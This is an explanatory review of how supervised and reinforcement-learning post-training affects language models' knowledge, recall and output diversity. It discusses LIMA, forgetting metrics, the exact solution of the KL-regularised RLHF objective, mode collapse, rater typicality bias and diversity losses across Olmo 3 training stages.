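Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, suggest why tuning might do little harm to a model's abilities. According to their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. A small set of good examples should then be enough to align it. They tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights, without reinforcement learning, on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses, 750 of them from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and a story-writing forum.

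Crowd workers compared the result, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. It failed on four of 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data.

These results show that a strong base model needs few examples to become a decent assistant. They don't show that tuning is harmless, because Zhou and colleagues did not test whether LIMA had lost any of its base model's abilities. They also don't show that larger amounts of tuning only change the format. Olmo 3's Think line had over two thousand times as many SFT examples as LIMA, so it could have learned and forgotten much more. Even LIMA needed more data for some behaviour, since it still gave unsafe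 responses to four of ten malicious prompts after training on 13 safety examples.

A model can also learn to follow instructions without seeing any during tuning. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained two 7B models on responses alone, so the training data didn't show which response belonged to which request. A judge model still preferred these models to ordinary instruction-tuned versions more than 40% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base models won less than 10% of the time against the same instruction-tuned versions.

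Hewitt and colleagues then tuned models, each on just one kind of text: poems, recipes, solutions to school mathematics problems, short Python programs or records of chess games. Every kind except chess produced models that roughly followed general instructions. A model tuned only on mathematics solutions usually responded to a request for tiramisu with a normal-looking recipe.

Their explanation is that a base model already gives a suitable response a higher probability than a good response to some unrelated request. It gives other text, such as further questions, a higher probability still, so a simple change can bring the suitable response to the top. To show how simple, they wrote three rules by hand that score every possible next token $w$, and combined them with the base model's probabilities:

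$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\mathrm{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. The first rule gradually raises the probability of ending the response. The second makes a short list of tokens less likely, including some formatting characters and words such as "I" and "should". The third penalises words already in the response. With these rules and no further training, Llama-2-7B won about 24% of comparisons against a version tuned on LIMA's data.

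This is the best evidence that following instructions is mostly a matter of selection, at least for chat. It also complicates the warning from Sun and Dredze's classification experiments, because narrow data does not always produce narrow behaviour. Poems and recipes require a model to write at length, which may be why their effects were so different from those of one-word labels. Neither LIMA nor these experiments measured factual knowledge, so they can't rule out a loss of it.

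### Counting the answers a model loses and gains

Harmon and colleagues looked for such losses question by question, in nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 sub-benchmarks. They call a question forgotten if the model got it right before a training stage and wrong after it. The opposite change is "backward transfer", or simply a gain. They then correct both counts for lucky guesses. If $F$ is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, $k$ the number of options and $a$ the accuracy before or after training, the corrected figure is

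$$F_{\mathrm{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{(1-a_{\mathrm{pre}})(1-a_{\mathrm{post}})}{k-1},\; 0\right)$$

The correction for gains subtracts the same amount.

Suppose a test has 400 questions with four options each, and a model gets 340 right both before and after post-training. Its score is 85% each time, but 23 right answers have become wrong and 23 wrong ones have become right. Guessing among four options produces about three wrong answers for every right one, so a model with 60 wrong answers before training probably guessed about 20 others correctly. After training it gets 15% of questions wrong, so about three of those 20 should turn wrong by chance. Subtracting three from both the losses and the gains leaves about 20 real losses and 20 real gains, each 5% of the test, that don't show up in the average score.

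The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B changed in a very similar way. On liberal arts subjects, it lost 5.3% of questions and gained 4.6% after correction, so its average moved by less than one point.

The next table gives corrected losses and gains for four tuned models, as percentages of all questions. "Written mathematics" covers problems without answer options.

| Model and type of tuning | Lost overall | Gained overall | Lost in "culture" | Gained in written mathematics |
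|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction tuning | 6.7 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 11.8 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning training | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 54.8 |
| OpenMath2 8B, mathematics only | 28.8 | 4.2 | 49.9 | 14.6 |

The first three models gained more than they lost. Harmon and colleagues conclude that widely used post-training causes far less forgetting than earlier research on sequential training suggested. Losses were generally smaller when the training data was broad, and the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning made little difference in the reasoning models the researchers compared.

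The losses are still not trivial. Instruction tuning made the 14B Qwen model lose correct answers on 23.4% of questions in the "knowledge" category and gain them on 5.1%. The category names are imprecise, though. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes a task about counting objects. Some of the apparent forgetting in narrowly trained models also came from the format of their answers. Code-trained models sometimes put the answer inside a program or replied with a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues used another model to extract such answers, which mainly corrected the outliers.

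Two features of the method could make tuning look better than it is. First, the correction assumes that a model guesses afresh after training, but a tuned model may well repeat its base model's guess. Fewer answers would then change by chance, and the formula would subtract too much from the losses. Second, on MMLU, the base models answered directly after seeing examples, while the instruction-tuned models reasoned step by step first. That reasoning may account for some of the gains and may also have made up for some lost knowledge.

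The drop in s1.1-7B's MMLU-Pro score seems better explained by the 5,000-token limit that Xie and colleagues used than by lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens. On their tests, which did not include MMLU-Pro, s1.1-7B failed 7.7% of questions that the Qwen model it came from had answered correctly, but it correctly answered another 9.1% that the Qwen model had failed.

### Reasoning models can be better at recall

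*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah, 2025) reports that reasoning models are better at remembering facts that belong to a structured system. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reinforcement learning traded knowledge for reasoning. The test was MedConceptsQA, which has multiple-choice questions on, for example, what a medical code stands for. The table gives accuracy for four versions of Qwen2.5-32B, based on the majority answer from three runs. The distilled version learned by imitating the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1.

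| Version | Plain question | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 40.4% |
| Distilled | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | 37.9% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning | 48.2% | 50.5% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models search. Medical codes form a hierarchy, in which code 57.95 (replacing a urinary catheter) sits among the bladder procedures. A reasoning model tends to work down from the chapter to the code, while an instruction-tuned model tries to name the answer at once. The structured prompt tells every model to write out the hierarchy first and then assess each option. In a larger pair of models, this prompt cut DeepSeek-R1's lead over the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 from 23.7 points to 7.5, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the instruction-tuned model. The base model's 22.1% on the plain question is no better than guessing among four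 options, so it provides almost no evidence of what that model had stored.

The advantage has limits. On questions that asked for the nearest shared category of two patent codes, DeepSeek-V3 recalled short paths better than DeepSeek-R1, which led only on longer ones, though there were just 20 questions at each length. With the structured prompt, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-235B also beat its reasoning version on medical codes, by 63.1% to 58.0%. The developers of these models have not published their full training recipes, so reinforcement learning may not be the only difference between the versions.

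Writing more before answering can itself help a model recall facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning brings out correct answers that are otherwise effectively out of reach. The extra tokens let the model do more computation, and writing down related facts helps it recall the one it needs. If it invents those related facts, though, the final answer is more often wrong. Models trained on mathematics and code don't automatically use reasoning well for recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026), simply telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step improved its recall by just over one point on two sets of factual questions.

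Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded three instruction-tuned models for each correct factual answer and told them to answer directly, without written reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models could not score well by memorising answers from training. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Across the three models and three sets of questions, accuracy rose by about 27% relative to its starting level. It did not rise meaningfully on SimpleQA, a much harder set.

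Reinforcement learning mostly moved probability to answers that the models could already produce. With 256 samples per question, the earlier model could usually produce the facts that reinforcement learning had made more likely. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether the same is true of mathematical reasoning. Yang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and did not test the base models, so some of the gain may reverse a loss from instruction tuning.

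The drop in Olmo 3's factual recall may reflect what its reinforcement learning rewarded, which was mathematics, code, instruction-following and chat. When Yang and colleagues rewarded correct facts, the PopQA score of OLMo-2-7B, an older model in the same family, rose from 21.1% to 27.5%. Reinforcement learning apparently doesn't have to damage recall, but it may when the reward doesn't depend on recall.

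### What common benchmarks miss

Nearly all these experiments measure whether a model answers a question correctly or whether a judge likes its response. These scores can stay high while other properties of the output change, as GPT-4's calibration did. For example, when Bai and colleagues tried to measure gender bias, they found that after RLHF their models were less than a tenth as likely to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. So few gendered completions remained that the bias scores would have been mostly noise. They warned that RLHF narrows the range of a model's output and makes rigidly formatted tests harder to interpret. Benchmarks can also miss gains, including the ease of use that Leike emphasises.

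Selecting some responses also makes others less likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. This is harmless for a trivia question if the correct answer becomes more likely and wrong ones become less likely. But a request for a story has many good responses, and some of them may become less likely only because the training data favoured a different style.

One of the hand-written rules in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* lowers the probability of certain words, partly because the base model was too likely to respond with "I don't know". The rule made the model more helpful, but it applies to every prompt, including those where "I don't know" would be the right response.

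A response that becomes less likely in this way may be suppressed rather than erased, so enough sampling might still find it. That helps little if someone reads only one response. Yang and colleagues' experiments recovered facts from 256 samples because a judge model that had the correct answers could pick them out. A story or an essay has no answer key, so a user would have to read the samples and choose.

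## The view that some losses are built into the training objectives

Pre-training and preference training set different targets for the same probabilities. Suppose 40% of people who complete the phrase "Time is like" write "a river", and the rest choose other metaphors. A model that predicts text perfectly would give "a river" a probability of 40%, while a model that gets the highest possible average rating would always give the completion that raters like best. No single set of probabilities can do both for the same prompt, unless raters like all the completions equally. If this argument is right, any training that rewards some responses above others makes the model lose part of the range of human text, however careful the developer is.

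### The exact solution of the RLHF objective

The KL penalty is a compromise between these two targets, and a little algebra shows where the compromise ends up. For one prompt, RLHF looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

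The terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a proper set of probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible result. Under $\pi^*$, the probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. Lambert derives the same result in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training and notes that DPO starts from it.

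Suppose a model knows four metaphors for time, with the probabilities and rewards in this table:

| Metaphor | Old probability | Reward | New, β = 0.5 | New, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 40% | 1 | 73% | 90% |
| A thief | 30% | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| A wheel | 20% | 0 | 5% | 0.8% |
| A dripping tap | 10% | 0 | 2% | 0.4% |

With β at 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies the old probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A reward of 0.5 multiplies it by about 2.7, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. The four products are 2.96, 0.82, 0.20 and 0.10, and dividing each by their total of 4.07 gives the new probabilities.

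At this setting, total collapse scores slightly lower than leaving the model unchanged. Always answering "a river" earns the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.46, for a score of 0.54. The unchanged model scores 0.55, and the exact solution scores 0.70. But halving β raises the probability of "a river" in the exact solution to 90%.

### Why common settings aim at one kind of output

Researchers speak of mode collapse when a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few of the good responses. It could be an accident of imperfect training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it is often what the objective calls for, even with unlimited computing and perfect optimisation. They compare two responses under the exact solution, where $Z$ cancels out:

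$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose two stories were equally likely before training, and β is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. If the reward model scores one story 0.1 higher, that story becomes $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, or more than $10^{43}$ times. A reward model could easily score two good stories 0.1 apart for no good reason.

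*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same solution to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The two results are compatible because the proof only requires that every response that was possible before training keeps a probability above zero. A response that is $10^{43}$ times less likely than its rival meets that condition, but nobody will ever sample it.

When good responses earn exactly the same reward, however, as correct answers do in RLVR, the reward term vanishes and their ratio stays the same as in the base model. If "a river" and "a thief" both counted as correct and the other two answers as wrong, a very weak penalty would take them to 57% and 43%, the same 4-to-3 ratio as before. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, the solution approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers as β approaches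 zero. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a problem, because training never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. That is a fair complaint if the base model strongly favoured one answer. Otherwise, "designed to mode collapse" is too strong a description of the equal-reward case.

In practice, training can narrow a model's outputs more than the exact solution to the training objective would. GX-Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally, so the exact solution would have kept the model's original mix of answers. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer. Most of these ended on 1, which the model gave more often at the start, and the rest on 2.

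The likely reason is that the reward does not correct a chance imbalance between correct answers. As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the training signal in RLVR depends only on whether a response is correct, so a model that repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives varied correct answers. A weak KL penalty does little to correct the imbalance.

A model can also fail to learn rare responses because it never generates them during training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B initially produced it about 3.5% of the time and eventually learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned, although with a weak penalty the exact solution to the training objective gives the quotation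 nearly all the probability.

Another common explanation is that the losses come from the type of KL divergence used in training. RLHF uses reverse KL, which averages over the tuned model's own responses and so doesn't directly penalise the model when it stops giving a good response. Forward KL averages over the starting model's responses, so it does penalise this. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) both attribute the losses to reverse KL and propose alternatives.

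GX-Chen and colleagues reply that reverse KL has this effect only when a model is too simple to match its target, and that a large network can match a target with many peaks. In their analysis, a forward KL penalty also gives concentrated solutions at common settings, though less concentrated ones. In the metaphor example with β at 0.25, "a river" would get 81% under the forward penalty instead of 90%. The strength of the penalty and the gaps between rewards matter more than the choice of divergence.

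### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far the rewards have been given numbers, but in RLHF they come from people, who may like a response partly because it is ordinary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They connect it to findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and tend to believe statements that are easy to process. Their model of the reward is

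$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how useful the response really is, the base model's log-probability stands for how familiar the text is, and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to familiarity. The last term is noise that affects all responses to a prompt equally, so it cancels out. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

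$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them. Suppose the four metaphors are equally good and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so that $\gamma$ is 2. Squaring and rescaling the old probabilities changes them from 40, 30, 20 and 10% to 53, 30, 13 and 3%. Unbiased raters would have left them unchanged. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because it would learn the bias more accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help either.

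The main evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

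In four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in about 52 to 62% of pairs. This second test is weaker because it doesn't hold quality constant, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one dataset.

Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer is probably more helpful and more predictable than a muddled one. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which text sampled to be improbable was often incoherent, so some of the measured "bias" may be a sensible preference for coherent writing. The same study found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences when it judges other writing. This is mildly reassuring for developers who use models as raters, because a model whose writing has narrowed may still judge as broadly as before.

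The size of $\alpha$ also needs careful interpretation, because the team fitted it to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. $\gamma$ would then be about 1.1 with β at 0.05, roughly like lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.9, but 6.7 with β at 0.001. The ratings support the direction of the effect, but its strength depends heavily on the penalty β.

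### Predicting text and acting on a goal

The exact solution also implies that tuning makes a model worse at its original task of predicting human text, because any departure from the frequencies in that text raises the cross-entropy loss. If human writers use the four metaphors in the same proportions as the untuned model, its average loss on them is 1.28. Tuning raises the loss to 1.58 with β at 0.5 and to 2.27 with β at 0.25.

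Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned by RLHF on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, recent news and chat transcripts. The tuned models predicted the text less well on all nine, even the chat transcripts, which resemble their tuning data. The team then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection. The tuned models improved but still did worse than the base models.

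Li and colleagues suggest that the loss comes partly from the demands of writing long, coherent responses, and not only from the reward. To write such a response, a model has to be able to predict what it will write later, which is hard if every next token is very uncertain. But a model that predicts other people's text has to preserve that uncertainty. When the tuned models continued their own text, they gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

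The responses also shared what Li and colleagues call anchor spans, passages that recur word for word and in the same order, like the headings of an outline. The team sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. On average, a quarter of the tuned model's responses to a prompt shared a passage about a sentence long, even though the team had adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model varied their wording about equally overall.

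This argument explains why a response should become predictable once it is under way, but it explains less well why 100 separate responses should follow the same outline. A writer could choose a plan at random for each response and then stick to it, which would make each response coherent and the set varied. Li and colleagues answer that returning to passages that have earned a high reward is safer than exploring new ones. Their answer describes how training tends to go, but it doesn't prove that a good agent has to be repetitive.

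### How weak the penalty is

GX-Chen and colleagues' most striking number depends on a β of 0.001, and developers' settings vary widely. The first project to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen target. According to Lambert, developers now mostly use a small fixed value or, in many RLVR recipes, no KL penalty at all. Open-instruct, a public training codebase, uses 0.05. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response about seven times as likely as another, but a gap of 1 makes it nearly 500 million times as likely. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the solution as halving β.

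The KL penalty is getting weaker in recent models. Lambert lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2 through K3 as having none, like Olmo 3. He and his colleagues also dropped it from TMax, their recipe for training agents that work in the command line, because even a small penalty lowered the reward.

Without a penalty, the exact solution above no longer applies. The objective is highest when all the probability is on the responses with the highest reward, and if several are tied, any mixture of them is equally good. The objective therefore doesn't reward variety, but Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty, because it learns from the model's own samples. Experiments are needed to determine how far a model narrows in this case.

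### Whether the reward has to leave variety out

Standard RLHF can narrow a model even when the ratings are varied and honest. Reward models usually assume that the odds of raters preferring one response to another are $e$ to the power of the reward gap. If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, the gap is about 0.41. If the two responses were equally likely before RLHF, and β (the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original model) is 1, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters' preferences, but with β at 0.1 it gives A 98% of the time.

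*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that this amplification of majority preferences happens generally. It proposes splitting the KL penalty into one term that rewards variety and another that keeps the model close to its starting point, so that developers can set each separately.

Developers can also change the reward itself. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of any sufficiently good response that the starting model rarely gives, by just enough to cancel its disadvantage. If "a river" and "a thief" both count as good enough, then with β at 0.5 each ends up with a probability of 48%. They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with open-ended questions, sampling ten responses to each. The best version produced about 4.6 distinct kinds of response, compared with 3.9 after ordinary training and 4.0 before training, and its responses also scored higher on a separate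 reward model. But by a measure based on similarity of meaning, they were still less varied than before training.

Other methods challenge the same premise. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. "A river" and "a thief" would end up with probabilities of 67% and 33%. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) adds a small bonus for responses that differ from one another and proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the best model still gives only correct answers but covers more of them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a model's success rate by a measure of how closely its responses resemble human ones, so the model has to do well on both.

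These methods show that training for reward need not end in a single answer. They don't remove the basic conflict, because none of them restores "a wheel" to its old probability of 20% if raters think it is a bad metaphor. They also rely on the reward being accurate. If a flawed reward model rates a bad story highly, spreading probability over all highly rated stories makes the bad one more common.

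### Whether one model could do both on request

The derivation applies to each prompt separately, so it allows a network to answer "a river" when a user asks for the best metaphor and still reproduce the full range of human writing when the prompt looks like a web page. InstructGPT is a partial example, since mixing pre-training text into its RLHF protected most of its test scores.

Li and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a network of fixed size must make some trade-off, because good predictors and good agents behave so differently. They also think a prompt alone can't turn a base model into a reliable agent, because prompts rarely specify everything the user wants and one odd token can make the rest of the text go wrong. They suggest a system that uses two separate models. They tried and failed to restore prediction by further training, which supports their argument, but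 they say this shows only that recovery isn't trivial. They tested only a few models, which are now old, and didn't show that the networks had run out of capacity.

Current tuned models do seem to have difficulty switching from one favoured answer to a full range. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should all be equally likely. More than 94% of calls produced the same option. In some cases the favourite was over a million times as likely as an alternative, too large a gap for any permitted temperature setting to close. Yet the models could describe the right probabilities when asked, which is why a prompt that requests several responses with their probabilities can recover some variety. The models retain information about the range, so this ability, at least, is suppressed rather than erased.

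### Which losses the mathematics forces

If a model's probabilities match human text for some prompt, training that raises its average reward on that prompt must make its predictions of human text worse. No other set of probabilities gives as high an average reward as the exact solution while staying closer to the starting model in KL divergence. In the metaphor example, raising the average reward from 0.55 to 0.83 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.25. A later section covers separate proofs that connect a model's breadth with hallucination.

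How much variety is lost beyond that minimum depends on the strength of the penalty, whether equally good responses get equal rewards, and whether raters favour familiar text (typicality bias). A developer could change all three, though typicality bias would be the hardest to remove because it comes from the raters.

Losses during instruction tuning need a different explanation, because that stage has no reward. Lambert shows that its training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the full spread of the example responses, so a model trained on narrow examples will produce a narrow range of responses. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its variety at this stage and that the amount varied with the data, which the RLHF formula can't account for. The tuning method also matters, as *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports more varied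 stories from a modified form of supervised tuning than from the standard one.

The derivation also doesn't cover prompts that the developer never used in tuning. For example, it doesn't imply that GPT-3's translation score had to fall. That score fell because the model uses the same weights for the rewarded task and everything else.

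## Whether tuning causes the loss of variety or reveals it

The RLHF objective can make a model's responses more alike, and so can raters' preference for familiar text. Neither applies to supervised fine-tuning, so it matters at which stage the variety disappears. Better tuning data might preserve variety if tuning is what removes it. But if base models already give some responses much higher probability than others, tuning may only reveal this, and changing the data would then have little effect.

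### How researchers found the loss

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models after SFT and after RLHF. The models summarised Reddit posts or followed general instructions, and the team sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. RLHF gave better responses than SFT, even to prompts unlike the training data, but its responses to any one prompt varied much less. On some measures, responses to different prompts also became more alike. The comparison began with the SFT model, so it couldn't measure how much variety SFT itself had removed from the base model.

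Models from different developers also give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chats, and sampled 50 responses from each model to each request. They compared the responses with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a self-help page, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues list pre-training data, alignment and memorisation among the possible causes and leave the question open.

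*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the models. It found that two responses expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically have a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72 because they answer the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, so a score of 0.75 is no sign that two responses repeat the same idea. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured score above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not explain all of their similarity.

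Nobody knows how varied people's answers would be to the requests given to the models. "Time is a river" is an old metaphor, so a group of people might repeat it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses, but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### How to measure variety

To find where variety is lost, Karouzos and colleagues tested their 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including arithmetic, code, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, removed any written reasoning, and compared the final answers.

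Their main measure is semantic diversity. If $e_i$ is the embedding of response $i$ and there are $K$ responses, it is one minus the average similarity of all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

$D$ is 0 when all the responses mean the same thing and close to 1 when they have nothing in common.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct responses, or "modes". It arranges the similarities in a $K \times K$ table, divides them by $K$, and takes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1:

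$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Sixteen identical responses score 1, two unrelated groups of eight identical responses score 2, and sixteen unrelated responses score 16. Most real sets are harder to interpret. If fifteen responses are identical and one is unrelated, the score is about 1.3. If every pair of responses has a similarity of 0.8, the score is about 2.7. A score near 3 can therefore mean three repeated ideas or sixteen loosely similar ones.

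Of the other two measures, lexical diversity counts the different sequences of one to five tokens, adjusted for length. Logical diversity uses a model to classify whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It is 0 when all the responses imply one another and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The table shows how each stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's and averaged over the 15 tasks.

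| Model line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct are trained with the same three methods but lose variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the SFT data. The responses in Think's data came from two related models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider set of sources, including three generations of GPT models. DPO then reduced variety only slightly in Think, which had little left, and much more in Instruct.

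This could explain why earlier studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, for example, distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished responses, and reports that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. The Olmo results suggest that the loss from a stage also depends on the model's state when that stage begins.

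Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. Instruct's 38% loss after SFT is therefore the net effect of both rounds, and the second round restored part of what the first removed, a median of 40% across tasks. At least some of the lost variety was thus recoverable with different data, although the new data may also have taught the model new ways to respond.

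The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety on average, so reinforcement learning without a KL penalty doesn't necessarily narrow a model much. But these models also hardly changed in other ways. On a single attempt they solved 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems, much like the base model. The average also obscures some large losses. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, three of the six models kept only about half of the base model's variety.

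On story prompts, Think's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so its stories became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. A measure that only counted different words would have shown a gain. Think's largest losses of semantic diversity, almost 80%, were on questions about contested values and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

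Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip their written reasoning, to test whether it was steering every response to the same answer. Summaries became more varied, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that skipping the reasoning never restores variety. For Reddit posts, semantic diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and news summaries also became more varied. Quality fell sharply on at least one of the news sets, so the extra variety may include bad summaries. On most other tasks, the change was small.

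### Separating wrong answers from real narrowing

A base model that gets half its sums wrong will give more varied answers than a model that gets them right. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all responses and once over only the correct ones. For example, if tuning lowers diversity from 0.30 to 0.10 over all responses and from 0.20 to 0.10 over correct ones, half of the total drop of 0.20 is real narrowing among correct answers. The other half comes from the removal of errors.

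The real share was 83% on IFEval, 57 to 64% on the mathematics tests, 38% on MBPP (short Python problems) and under 10% on HumanEval. Even on HumanEval, though, a separate measure of program structure showed that Think's correct solutions were similar to each other.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, it benefits less from voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. With 16 samples on GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think was already at 93%, so it had little room to improve, but its answers were also nearly identical, so extra samples added little independent information. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the samples tended to agree on the misconception.

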